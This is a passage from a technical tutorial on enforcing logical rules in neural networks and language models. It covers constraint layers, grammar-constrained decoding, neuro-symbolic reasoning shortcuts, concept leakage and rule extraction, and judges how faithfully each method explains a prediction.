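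A shield has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless now and make a violation unavoidable later. A car travelling at 14 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop. To enforce the rule "never enter the junction on red", the shield has to force braking while the car is at least 14 metres from the line, which requires a model of how the car moves. The guarantee holds only if that model is accurate, so a wet road, which lengthens the stopping distance, would invalidate it. The guarantee also depends on perception, since the shield will not intervene if the camera network misses a red light.

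### What the correction does to accuracy

A neural network's outputs can need a lot of correction. On the driving videos of Giunchiglia and colleagues, the six detectors from 2022 had a violation rate of over 90% at the lowest threshold tested and 99% at the highest. Some of the violations were missing labels, because two of the rules require every detected object to have certain labels, and an empty prediction breaks them. But all six detectors also reported traffic lights that were red and green at once.

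Giunchiglia and colleagues then used a solver to replace each violating prediction with a permitted one. Finding the permitted prediction that changes the fewest labels is computationally hard in general, but for these 243 rules it took at most a few milliseconds. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the detection scores of all six models by up to 0.4 points out of 100. Favoring changes to labels that the model tended to get wrong instead left the score the same or raised it by less than 0.2 points.

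Buleshnyi and colleagues found a clearer benefit on their artificial tasks, where the smallest repair raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.9 points at three levels of rule strictness. The difference is partly due to scoring, because they counted an output as correct only if every label was right. Since all the true outputs satisfied the rule, a prediction that broke it was already wrong, and repairing it could not lower the score. The driving score assesses labels separately, so a repair that changes a correct label can lower it. A built-in layer like Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz's did less well than the solver in this comparison, changing accuracy by between +1.0 and −1.6 points, with margins of error of about one point.

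More recently, Konathala and colleagues measured how often a path-finding output was a valid path and how often it was the one with the lowest total weight.

| Network | Valid, 12 × 12 map | Cheapest, 12 × 12 map | Valid, 30 × 30 map | Cheapest, 30 × 30 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Layer in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Layer after training only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
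| Layer throughout | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

On the larger map, every path was valid, but seven out of eight were not the lowest-cost path. The semantic probabilistic layer exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example even on the smaller map, although Ahmed and colleagues had used it on maps of that size. This may be because the two teams wrote the path rule differently.

The second row of the table matters most for explanation. When Konathala and colleagues trained a network with the layer and then removed the layer, the network produced about as many invalid paths as one trained without it. The network had not learned the rule, and nearly all the benefit came from the correction at the end, as with the "A but B" rule.

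### Masking tokens in language models

Language models often have to produce text that another program can read, such as JSON, a data format with strict rules about braces, quotation marks and commas. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Grammar-constrained decoding adds a mask, which sets a token's probability to zero if no valid text could begin with the output so far followed by that token. The decoder then rescales the remaining probabilities and picks the next token from them.

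*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that constrained decoding can run at close to the speed of unconstrained generation after preprocessing the grammar. It doesn't guarantee a complete output, though, because text can follow the grammar at every step and never finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports cases in which the model repeated itself endlessly, and notes that this also happens with ordinary formats like JSON, especially with smaller models.

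Masking also differs from the removal and renormalisation in the driving example. Suppose a model begins its answer with token A with probability 0.9 or token B with probability 0.1. Only 10% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are. The mask allows both tokens because each can lead to a valid answer. So 90% of the masked outputs begin with A, and the mask then forces them into a valid continuation.

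Exact conditioning asks how often valid answers begin with A when the model writes freely. Out of 1,000 free attempts, 900 begin with A and 90 of those are valid, while 100 begin with B and all are valid. A therefore accounts for 90 of the 190 valid answers, or 47%. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula:

exact probability of a token = model's probability × (chance of a valid ending after this token) / (chance of a valid ending before it)

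For token A this is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.47. The mask depends only on whether a valid ending is possible, not on how likely it is.

The distortion can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) considers strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 must consist entirely of zeros. There are 17 valid strings, so a model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce each valid one 1/17 of the time. Under masking, it produces 00000 half of the time, because it picks 0 as the first digit half of the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

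Computing the exact probabilities would mean adding up every possible continuation, which is not feasible for real models. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed an approximation called grammar-aligned decoding. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, the method uses stored samples from earlier runs to estimate each token's chance of leading to a valid ending, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly. The accuracy of the estimate depends on those samples. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask switched on and rewards it for the quality of its complete outputs.

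### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that language models solved fewer problems when they had to answer in a structured format. Many researchers blamed the mask. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the mask's effect from the effect of the formatting instructions. They asked models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions in a format such as JSON or XML, using the same instructions with and without a mask, and compared the results with free-form answers.

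In six open-weight models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy, or improved, when asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, lost 59 points in mathematics when a mask enforced XML, compared with fewer than three when it was only asked to use XML.

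Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend the mask more strongly. They prove that masking the answer cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the correct answer is valid and the model's reasoning stays fixed. At each step, the program divides an allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so the token's probability cannot fall. In experiments with eleven open-weight models, masking matched or beat free generation when the prompt and the required format were the same. For example, one small model's accuracy at joining the last letters of several names rose from 60.7% to 66.1% when a mask restricted the final answer.

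This proof is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose the correct answer in the A and B example is the only one that begins with B. The model gives it 10% with or without the mask, so the mask has done no harm, but exact conditioning would have given it 53%. The mask moved all the probability of the invalid answers to the valid answers beginning with A.

The two studies still differ on whether masks reduce accuracy in practice, and I think two differences in method explain much of this. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it, so a mask raises measured accuracy by fixing the format. Lee and colleagues tried to recover answers from badly formatted text, which removes most of that gain. The proof also does not cover masks applied while the model is still reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that such a mask could help or hurt,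 depending on which lines of reasoning it excludes. For most uses, the evidence favours letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer.

### What a guarantee explains

The rule and the layer that enforces it fully explain why the driving system can never report a red light together with "no stop". Such a clear explanation is rare for neural networks. It is possible here because the layer excludes that combination for every image, whatever the network's weights.

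The rule only partly explains why the car stopped at a particular junction. The final output depends on both the raw output and the rule, so the rule explains only the difference between the raw and final outputs. In the worked example, it explains why "no stop" became "stop", but not why the network gave "red light" 0.6.

At another junction, the network might give 0.9 for a red light, 0.1 for a pedestrian and 0.95 for "stop". The raw prediction already obeys the rule, so the car would have stopped without the layer, and the rule doesn't explain the decision. If an engineer said that the car stopped because the traffic rule required it, the explanation would be plausible but false, even though the output satisfies the rule.

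Some layers explain slightly more than others. If the layer of Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz receives 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "stop", it copies the 0.9 to "stop", so "the system stopped because its red light score was high" correctly describes that last step. However, a network trained without the layer might have given "stop" a much higher score than 0.2. Whenever there really is a red light, the training loss accepts the red light score in place of the "stop" score, so the network has little reason to raise "stop" itself.

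Developers should therefore log both the raw and the constrained output for every prediction. Stoian and colleagues show why with pairs of images from the driving videos. One raw prediction labels the same person as both a pedestrian and a cyclist, moving both towards the car and away from it. The corrected version looks sensible, and anyone who saw only that version would not know how contradictory the raw labels were. Stan and colleagues likewise include reports of rule violations among the records that an audit needs.

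Recording how much probability the constraint removed also helps. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures the distortion at each step as log(1/α), where α is the probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens. In the driving example, this equals the semantic loss of 0.45. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that this number is small when the model already gives valid tokens high probability and large when the mask overrides the model. For a language model, the record should cover every token. In the A and B example, the number is zero at the first token, because the mask allows both, and reaches 2.3 only after the model has generated A.

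A rising number is a useful warning because the constrained output will look valid no matter how badly the network performs. A format check alone would not have detected GPT-5.4 nano's 59-point drop in mathematics.

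## Computing the prediction through the rules

In the designs so far, the network calculates a score for "stop", and the rule penalises or corrects that score. In other designs, the network only predicts concepts, which are human-named intermediate variables such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logic program or rule layer derives the action from them. Researchers call these systems neuro-symbolic predictors. Because the rule is a step in the calculation, the derivation shows exactly how the system got from its concepts to its answer. It doesn't show how the network arrived at the concepts or guarantee that they mean what their names suggest.

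### A proof of "stop"

The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. It extends the logic programming language Prolog so a neural network can supply the probabilities of some facts. For the car, a developer would write two rules, "stop if there is a red light" and "stop if there is a pedestrian". The program treats "stop" as false when neither rule applies, so the car stops if and only if it detects a red light or a pedestrian.

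As Marconato and colleagues explain, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over every combination c from which the rules derive y

Suppose the network again gives 0.6 for a red light and 0.3 for a pedestrian. The probability of both is 0.18, of a red light alone 0.42, and of a pedestrian alone 0.12. These add up to 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is the probability of "go". The proof looks like this:

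- Stop (0.72), because at least one of these holds:
  - there is a red light (0.60, from the network)
  - there is a pedestrian (0.30, from the network)

The two probabilities add up to 0.90, but both facts hold in 0.18 of cases, and the program counts that overlap only once.

Anyone can check this proof by hand and use it to predict what the system would do if a concept changed. If the red light probability is set to zero, the probability of "stop" falls to exactly 0.30. The brake lights of the car in front can affect the action only by changing one of the two concept probabilities, because there is no other path from the image to the action. Neither a training penalty nor a correcting output layer guarantees this. The rules are also a hard constraint, because any answer that contradicts them has probability zero.

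Proofs can have several steps. In *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning*, Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues (2026) built a system that fills in missing facts about countries and families. One of its proofs places the United States in the Americas because it borders Canada, and Canada is in North America, which is in the Americas. Each step's score is either the score of its weakest premise or a combination of its premises' scores. The system keeps only the best-scoring rule, so a reader can trace the answer back to its starting facts. Those facts get their scores from an ordinary neural model, whose calculations can't be traced in the same way. The rules can also be wrong, since "a country is where its neighbour is" would put Egypt in Asia because it borders Israel.

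Relying on proofs also has a drawback. On the family data, the system ranked the right answer first for 76% of questions, compared with 65% for the neural model alone. But with ten guesses allowed, it stayed at 76%, while the neural model reached 95%. When Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues kept only questions whose answers the rules could prove, the system scored 100%, so it seems to have had no useful answers to the rest.

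### Language models that call a solver

Language models can take the network's place in this design. In LINC (Olausson et al., 2023), a language model translates a problem into first-order logic, and a theorem prover works out whether the conclusion is true, false or undetermined. The system repeats the translation several times and takes a majority vote. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu et al., 2023), the model writes a program in a language such as Python, with comments in English, and an ordinary interpreter or solver runs it.

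The solver's steps produce the answer, unlike a free-text chain of thought, which the model may not have followed. But the translation comes from the language model and is as opaque as any of its other outputs. Suppose a problem states that a car may not enter a junction unless the light is green and that the light is green, then asks whether the car may enter. One translation of the rule is "if the car may enter, the light is green", from which the solver concludes that the answer is undetermined. Another is "the car may enter if and only if the light is green", from which the solver concludes that the car may enter. Each conclusion follows from its translation, but the solver's steps don't show why the model chose that translation. A grammar mask could ensure that the formula is well formed, but not that it has the same meaning as the English.

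The English comments in Faithful Chain-of-Thought have no effect on the program when it runs, so they can be wrong without changing the answer. Variable names can mislead in the same way. Marconato and colleagues cite work by Stein and colleagues (2025) on "symbol hallucinations", in which a model that writes both concepts and a program reaches high accuracy with symbols that don't match what they name.

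### Predicting only through a chosen rule

The systems above need someone, or a language model, to supply the rules. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, proposed SELOR, which lets a network choose a rule for each input. For a restaurant review, the rule might be "if 'awesome' appears at least twice and 'tasty' at least once, the review is positive". SELOR replaces the network's last layer with a component that builds the "if" part one condition at a time, using only conditions that are true of the input. It then predicts from the rule:

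p(y | x) = Σ p(y | α) × p(α | x), summed over possible "if" parts α

Here p(α | x) is the probability that the network chooses α for input x, and p(y | α) is the probability of answer y given only α. In practice, SELOR samples a single rule per input.

To estimate p(y | α), SELOR looks at the training data. If 90% of the reviews that contain "awesome" at least twice are positive, the rule's confidence is about 0.9. A correction pulls this towards an even split when few examples match:

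p(y | α) = (matching examples with answer y + β) / (all matching examples + Kβ)

K is the number of possible answers, and β is set during training. With K = 2 and β = 1, a rule that is right for 9 of 10 matching reviews gets a confidence of 0.83, and one that is right for 900 of 1,000 gets 0.90. There are too many possible rules to count matches for each, so a second neural network learns to estimate these numbers from a sample of rules.

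The important condition is that p(y | α, x) = p(y | α), which means that once the rule α is known, the input x must provide no further help in predicting the answer y. Without this condition, as Lee and colleagues point out, the model could "cheat" by predicting directly from the input and displaying a rule that played no part in the prediction. Adding a connection from the input to the final layer could break the condition.

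A model could also evade it less visibly. If the component that chooses rules and the one that turns them into answers were trained together, and nothing tied a rule's confidence to the data, they could develop a code in which "the word 'is' appears" stands for "positive" and "the word 'the' appears" stands for "negative". Every prediction would then go through a rule that is true of the input, but the rule would only label a decision already made. SELOR largely prevents this by first training the estimator on how often each rule holds in the data, and only then training the network to choose rules. "Is" appears in good and bad reviews alike, so choosing that rule wouldn't lead to a confident answer.

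How the network chooses a rule remains opaque. For example, the review "Awesome trailer, awesome poster, dull film" satisfies both "'awesome' appears at least twice", which usually means a positive review, and "'dull' appears", which usually means a negative one. The network chooses between these conditions after processing the whole review, and its choice determines the answer. The chosen rule accurately describes the last step, but the real decision was which rule to use. Lee and colleagues aimed for what they call human precision, the degree to which people agree with the stated reasons. This is a form of plausibility, and a high score wouldn't show why the network chose one rule over the other.

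### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

DeepProbLog has a different weakness, which comes from its training. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so the training data often contains only the correct action. Suppose an image labelled "stop" shows a pedestrian and no red light, and the untrained network gives a probability of 0.6 for "red light" and 0.3 for "pedestrian". The log-probability of "stop" rises at a rate of 0.7/0.72, or 0.97, per unit increase in "red light", and 0.4/0.72, or 0.56, for "pedestrian". Training therefore raises both, but "red light" faster because it was already higher. If this continues, the network could learn to classify pedestrians as red lights.

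Researchers call this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut, a term from earlier work on networks that learn a series of tasks. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* formally defined it as a way of assigning concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. In the example, the car stops when it should, and its proof, "stop, because there is a red light", is valid, but there is no red light. More training of the same kind doesn't help, since the loss is already as low as it can be.

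We can count the shortcuts for a given rule. A scene can contain neither a red light nor a pedestrian, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. A deterministic network predicts one of these four combinations for each type of scene. To get every action right, it must predict "neither" for the empty scene, because only that combination leads to "go". For each of the other scenes, it can predict any of the three combinations that lead to "stop".

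| True scene | Correct action | Reports that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | 1 (neither) |
| Red light only | stop | 3 (red light, pedestrian, or both) |
| Pedestrian only | stop | 3 (the same) |
| Both | stop | 3 (the same) |

There are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to do this, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One swaps red lights and pedestrians, and another reports a red light every time the car has to stop. In general, the number of correct-looking assignments is

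Σ 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true scene g in the training data }

The sum runs over all assignments α from true scenes to reported concepts, β is the answer the rules derive, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If M combinations lead to the same answer and all of them occur in the data, that answer contributes a factor of M^M. Suppose the developer adds a "green light" concept and allows "go" only with a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Then seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and if all eight occurred there would be 7⁷, or 823,543, assignments.

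Gaps in the data make this problem worse. If no training image showed a red light and a pedestrian together, the network could output anything for that scene, and the original count would rise from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. But complete data wouldn't solve the problem, because all 27 assignments give the right action in every scene.

A shortcut is harmless if only correct, rule-abiding actions matter, but it becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives the example of an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on when people are in the road. Formal verification has the same problem, since a proof that the car always stops for the concept "pedestrian" doesn't guarantee that it stops for real pedestrians if the concept fails to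 detect them.

### Accurate answers from inaccurate concepts

The same paper reports a test of how often this happens, using DeepProbLog trained on BDD-OIA, a set of real driving images with 21 concepts and four actions. The scores below are F1 scores as percentages.

| System | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With a term that spreads out concept predictions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
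| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Network trained on concept labels alone, rules added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Concept bottleneck with extra unnamed concepts | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by three. Comparing only action scores would therefore have favored the system without concept labels, which had some of the worst concepts. For some actions, that system reported the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was. Concept labels also had limits, because annotators had often marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent, and all versions of DeepProbLog learned to do the same.

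The system in the last row of the table, from earlier work by Sawada and Nakamura, looks like the best compromise. It chooses the action using a weighted sum of all its concepts rather than a logic program. It learns some of those concepts without labels, so part of each prediction passes through variables that have no names.

On handwritten digits, where the concepts are easy to check, a system can score well on the final prediction and near zero on the concepts. In one task, the systems learned to add two digits from only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits, and a network trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 and 0.2. DeepProbLog's digit score rose to 96.2 when its training combined digit labels, a penalty for failing to reconstruct the image, and a term that spreads out predictions.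 None of the three fixed the problem alone.

To rule out missing data as the only cause, the paper also trained systems on all possible pairs and kept 30 near-perfect networks for each method. Between 83% and 100% of them had learned a shortcut, but none did when the network had to process each digit separately.

### Removing shortcuts or making them visible

Separate processing would also help in the car example. If the "red light" detector could depend only on whether there is a red light, and the "pedestrian" detector only on whether there is a pedestrian, only the intended one of the 27 assignments would remain. But a driving image doesn't come in separate pieces, so developers would need boxes around the objects, and the tools that draw them make mistakes.

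Another option is to train on a second task that uses the same concepts. Suppose the data also recorded what an ambulance should do in an emergency, which is to stop only for pedestrians. The network would have to report "red light only" correctly, since no other combination means "stop normally but go in an emergency". It could still confuse "pedestrian only" with "both", which leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 assignments. A second task helped in the digit experiments, where DeepProbLog scored 0.0 on the digits when it learned only addition, 37.6 when it learned only multiplication, and 99.8 when it learned both.

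Developers can look for shortcuts before training a model. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues released rsbench in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). It is a collection of configurable tasks with a tool that estimates the number of shortcuts from the rules and the data. They found that both purely neural and neuro-symbolic systems were far from learning good concepts reliably. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) instead checks whether the rules allow exactly one concept assignment, and proposes adding constraints when they allow more. For driving, a developer might add that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. This would make it harder for the model to report a pedestrian as a red light, provided that some images show a pedestrian and a green light together. In arithmetic, developers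 can't add constraints without changing what addition means.

After training, rsbench can measure concept collapse, the share of possible combinations that a network never reports. A network that reports only "neither" and "red light" has a collapse of 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A network that swaps red lights and pedestrians has a collapse of zero, so the measure does not detect the swap. Measuring either kind of error directly requires images with concept labels.

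A few labels can be enough to teach a network the intended concepts. In *Right for the Right Reasons: Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts via Prototypical Neurosymbolic AI*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave the network at least one labelled example per concept and made it classify new inputs by their similarity to these examples. With one label per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a version of the even-and-odd task, and from 25% to 94% on a task with patterns of coloured shapes. They also reported better concepts on the driving task, BDD-OIA. However, Marconato and colleagues' overview of these remedies lists no method that has removed every shortcut from that task, even with concept labels. Classifying by similarity works only if the network represents examples of the same concept similarly, which is easier to achieve for digits than for pedestrians at night.

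When shortcuts remain, the system can at least represent uncertainty about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several networks and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. One might label a pedestrian as "red light only" and another as "pedestrian only". Averaging them gives each combination a probability of 0.5, so "stop" still has a probability of 1, but the reason for stopping is uncertain. A single network that treats the concepts as independent can't represent this. With 0.5 for each concept, it would also give 0.25 to "neither", and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75. Assuming independence was harmless in the worked example, but here it means the system can't represent its uncertainty about the concepts without making worse driving predictions.

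All these counts assume that the rules are fixed and correct. If the system also learns the rules, wrong concepts and wrong rules can compensate for each other, and there can be many more shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels help less in this case, because a system can predict the concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rule.

### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020, are usually trained with concept labels. The network learns to predict the concepts, and a simple final layer, often a weighted sum, learns to predict the answer from them. Training with labels avoids many shortcuts, but it creates another way for a concept to differ from its name.

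The final layer typically receives a score such as 0.83 rather than just "yes" or "no". Suppose the car may turn right at some red lights. The network could learn to give "red light" a score of 0.80 when a turn is allowed and 0.95 when it isn't. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept would look perfectly accurate, but a final layer could use the difference to decide whether to turn. An explanation that listed "red light: yes" would leave out what decided the action. A fixed logical rule allows less of this problem, called concept leakage, because the rule can't learn what a particular score means, but a probability can still carry extra information.

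Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage for each concept as

leakage = max(0, I(c; y)/H(y) − I(c*; y)/H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the predicted score c or the true value c* reduces that uncertainty. Leakage is positive when the predicted score gives more information about the answer than the true value does. They found that high concept and task accuracy can coexist with leakage, and that continuous scores leak more than yes-or-no ones. Passing on only yes-or-no scores therefore reduces leakage, but the models that did so were often less accurate and harder to train.

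Leakage can be severe enough to make the concepts' names irrelevant. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear boundary can separate the classes in the network's internal representation, one can very probably still separate them after the representation passes through enough random, meaningless concepts. The number of concepts needed grows only in proportion to the size of the representation. A long list of sensible-looking concepts may therefore be no more informative about the decision than a list of random ones.

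*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two practical tests for this. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images, retrains the model, and checks its accuracy. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. The second replaces the model's concept scores with the true values. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on other information in the scores. One widely used design leaked strongly in these tests because its final layer predicted the answer from the continuous scores. Leakage also affects people who use such a model, since correcting a mistaken concept by hand can make the answer worse (*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2025).

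A low leakage score doesn't always mean that a model predicts through its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.052, while ECBM had only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts wouldn't help its predictions. Other models have a bypass around the concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats as a direct route for leakage. Removing the bypass can substantially reduce accuracy if the named concepts don't cover everything that matters for the prediction.

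Full coverage is especially unlikely in large language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer just before its output and a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The score of each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder outside the concept layer, so a user can calculate how much each named concept contributed. Madsen and colleagues found that larger models sent more of the prediction through concepts. Users can also see how much of the score is uninterpreted, which they can't do with a hidden leak, but the sum doesn't establish that a concept called "sarcasm" responds to sarcasm.

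### Which parts of the trace need testing

The part of each trace that is faithful by construction is the part that a person could recalculate.

| Design | Faithful by construction | Still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | From concept probabilities to the action | Whether the concepts mean what their names say |
| Language model with a solver | From the formulas or code to the answer | Whether the translation matches the problem |
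| SELOR | From the chosen rule to the answer | Why the network chose that rule |
| Concept bottleneck | From concept scores to the answer, if there is no bypass | What the concepts mean and what else their scores carry |

Checking concepts against human labels is a natural first test, but a concept can match every label while detecting something else. If the brake lights of the car in front come on at every red light in the test images, a "red light" concept that detects brake lights will score 100%. The proof "stop, because there is a red light" would then correctly describe the road but not what the network detected.

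Edited images can separate the two. One test in *CBM-Bench* replaces one attribute with another in synthetic pictures of birds, then checks whether the model detects the new attribute and stops reporting the old one. Another measures how much of a concept's attribution falls on the relevant part of the image. Alshami and colleagues found that concept predictions consistently relied too little on the right region, even in models with high concept accuracy. For the car, an engineer could again cover the traffic light, this time watching the "red light" probability. If it stays at 0.9 because of the brake lights, the logic program will still produce a valid proof that the car should stop.

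## Fitting rules to a trained network

Most trained networks have no rule layer and no named concepts, so anyone who wants rules has to derive them from the finished network. The result is usually a surrogate, which is a simpler, readable model fitted to imitate the network's outputs. It can cover all of a network's predictions or only one. Unlike the proofs in DeepProbLog, a surrogate plays no part in the prediction, so its rules may have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

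### Querying the network as a black box

Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996. It grows a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer:

1. TREPAN runs the network on the training examples and uses its answers as labels, including the wrong ones.
2. It picks the test that best separates the answers. A test can combine conditions, such as "at least two of these: red light, pedestrian, brake lights ahead".
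3. Before adding a test further down, it generates new inputs that would reach that point in the tree and runs the network on them. An ordinary decision tree has fewer examples to learn from at each level, but the network can label as many as TREPAN needs.
4. It extends the branch with the most to gain, measured as the share of inputs that reach the branch times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A branch that 30% of inputs reach, with 20% disagreement, scores 0.06 and comes before one that 10% reach, with 50% disagreement (0.05).
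5. It stops when the tree reaches a size limit or nearly all inputs in each branch have the same answer.

Each path through the finished tree is an if-then rule. *Learning Horn envelopes via queries from language models* (2024) applies the black-box approach to language models and extracts a logical formula instead of a tree.

In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) fitted a decision tree to a network that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant. The tree gave 14 rules, which they cut to four. Those four classified 92% of test cases correctly, compared with 94% for the network. On a diabetes dataset, they cut 31 rules to eight, which were 73% accurate, compared with 77% for the network.

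Alsowail and colleagues warn that the tree only approximates the network, although the conversion from tree to rules is exact. One of their pruning methods may make the rules match the network less closely. It removes rules one at a time and treats a rule as harmful if accuracy against the true diagnoses rises without it. A rule that correctly reproduces one of the network's mistakes would look harmful, so pruning can make the rules more accurate at diagnosis but less faithful to the network.

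### Reading the network's units

Decompositional methods look inside the network, at its weights or at the values its units take. Many older ones work through every layer in turn, which limits them to small networks. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, propose a method that can start from any single layer:

1. For each unit and each class, the program finds the threshold t that best separates that class from the others. It scores the threshold by its purity, the share of the class's inputs at or above t plus the share of other inputs below t. The maximum is 2.
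2. It keeps the units with the highest purity for each class and turns each into a true-or-false condition, such as "unit 12 is at or above its threshold".
3. It lists the combinations of conditions that occur for inputs of the class and joins them with "or".
4. A decision tree learner shortens this list.
5. To translate a condition into words, the program masks words in the input and checks which ones turn the condition off.

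Geng and colleagues applied this to DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained to sort tweets into four emotions. The last layer gave 114 clauses, or combinations of conditions, with about four to six conditions each. The main rule for sadness in that layer responded to words like "sad", "lost" and "depression", while the main rule for sadness in the first layer responded mostly to words like "the" and "of".

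The rules classified 80.58% of tweets correctly, and the network 80.59%. Both figures measure agreement with human labels, so they don't show how often the rules and the network agree with each other. If the two made their mistakes on entirely different tweets, they would disagree on about 39% of all tweets.

The masking step also tests only whether words affect units. To test whether a unit affects the answer, a researcher would have to change the unit's value and rerun the later layers.

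Geng and colleagues reported direct agreement with the network on smaller tasks. The results below are for separating gamma rays from other particles in telescope data.

| Method | What it uses | Agreement with the network | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | Outputs only | 85.4% | 58 |
| ECLAIRE | Internal units | 87.4% | 392 |
| CGXPlain | Internal units | 91.5% | 7 |
| NeuroLogic | Internal units | 90.8% | 6 |

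Access to the units helped here, but ECLAIRE needed 392 clauses to gain two points over C5.0. On a synthetic task where the answer depended on two inputs jointly, C5.0 agreed with the network only 53% of the time, while the other three methods reached at least 90%. C5.0 did poorly because it chooses one split at a time, and neither input is informative by itself.

### What fidelity can miss

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the network:

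fidelity = (1/N) Σ 1{ surrogate(xᵢ) = network(xᵢ) }

The sum counts the matches among N test inputs.

Suppose a driving network stops if and only if there is a red light, and ignores pedestrians. Someone tests the surrogate rule "stop if there is a pedestrian" on 1,000 scenes. Pedestrians tend to cross when cars have a red light, so the surrogate and the network agree in 960 scenes.

| Scene | Number | Network | Surrogate |
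|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and pedestrian | 480 | stop | stop |
| Neither | 480 | go | go |
| Red light only | 20 | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | 20 | go | stop |

The surrogate has 96% fidelity but gives the wrong cause. It mispredicts the network's output in all 40 scenes that have a red light or a pedestrian but not both, and only those scenes could have revealed the mistake. The developer's intended rule, "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", has even higher fidelity, at 98%. A safety team could take this as confirmation that the car stops for pedestrians, but it drives on in all 20 scenes where a pedestrian is the only reason to stop.

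The team would need scenes with only one of the two, either collected on purpose or made by editing images. More ordinary test scenes wouldn't help, because they would have the same correlation.

Fidelity can also be high because one answer is common. In one of the medical datasets that Geng and colleagues used, 8.7% of patients had the rarer type of tumour. A rule that ignored the patient's data and always gave the common type would be right for 91.3% of patients, more than any of the four extraction methods (87.9% to 90.7%). If the network rarely predicted the rarer type, this rule would also have high fidelity.

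### LIME, SHAP and Anchors

Local methods explain one prediction at a time. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, divides an input into parts, such as patches of an image or words of a text. It covers random combinations of parts, runs the network on each altered version, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs by minimising

Σ π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's output for the altered version z, g(z) is the weighted sum, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. Ω(g) penalises sums that use many parts. The fitted weights are the attribution.

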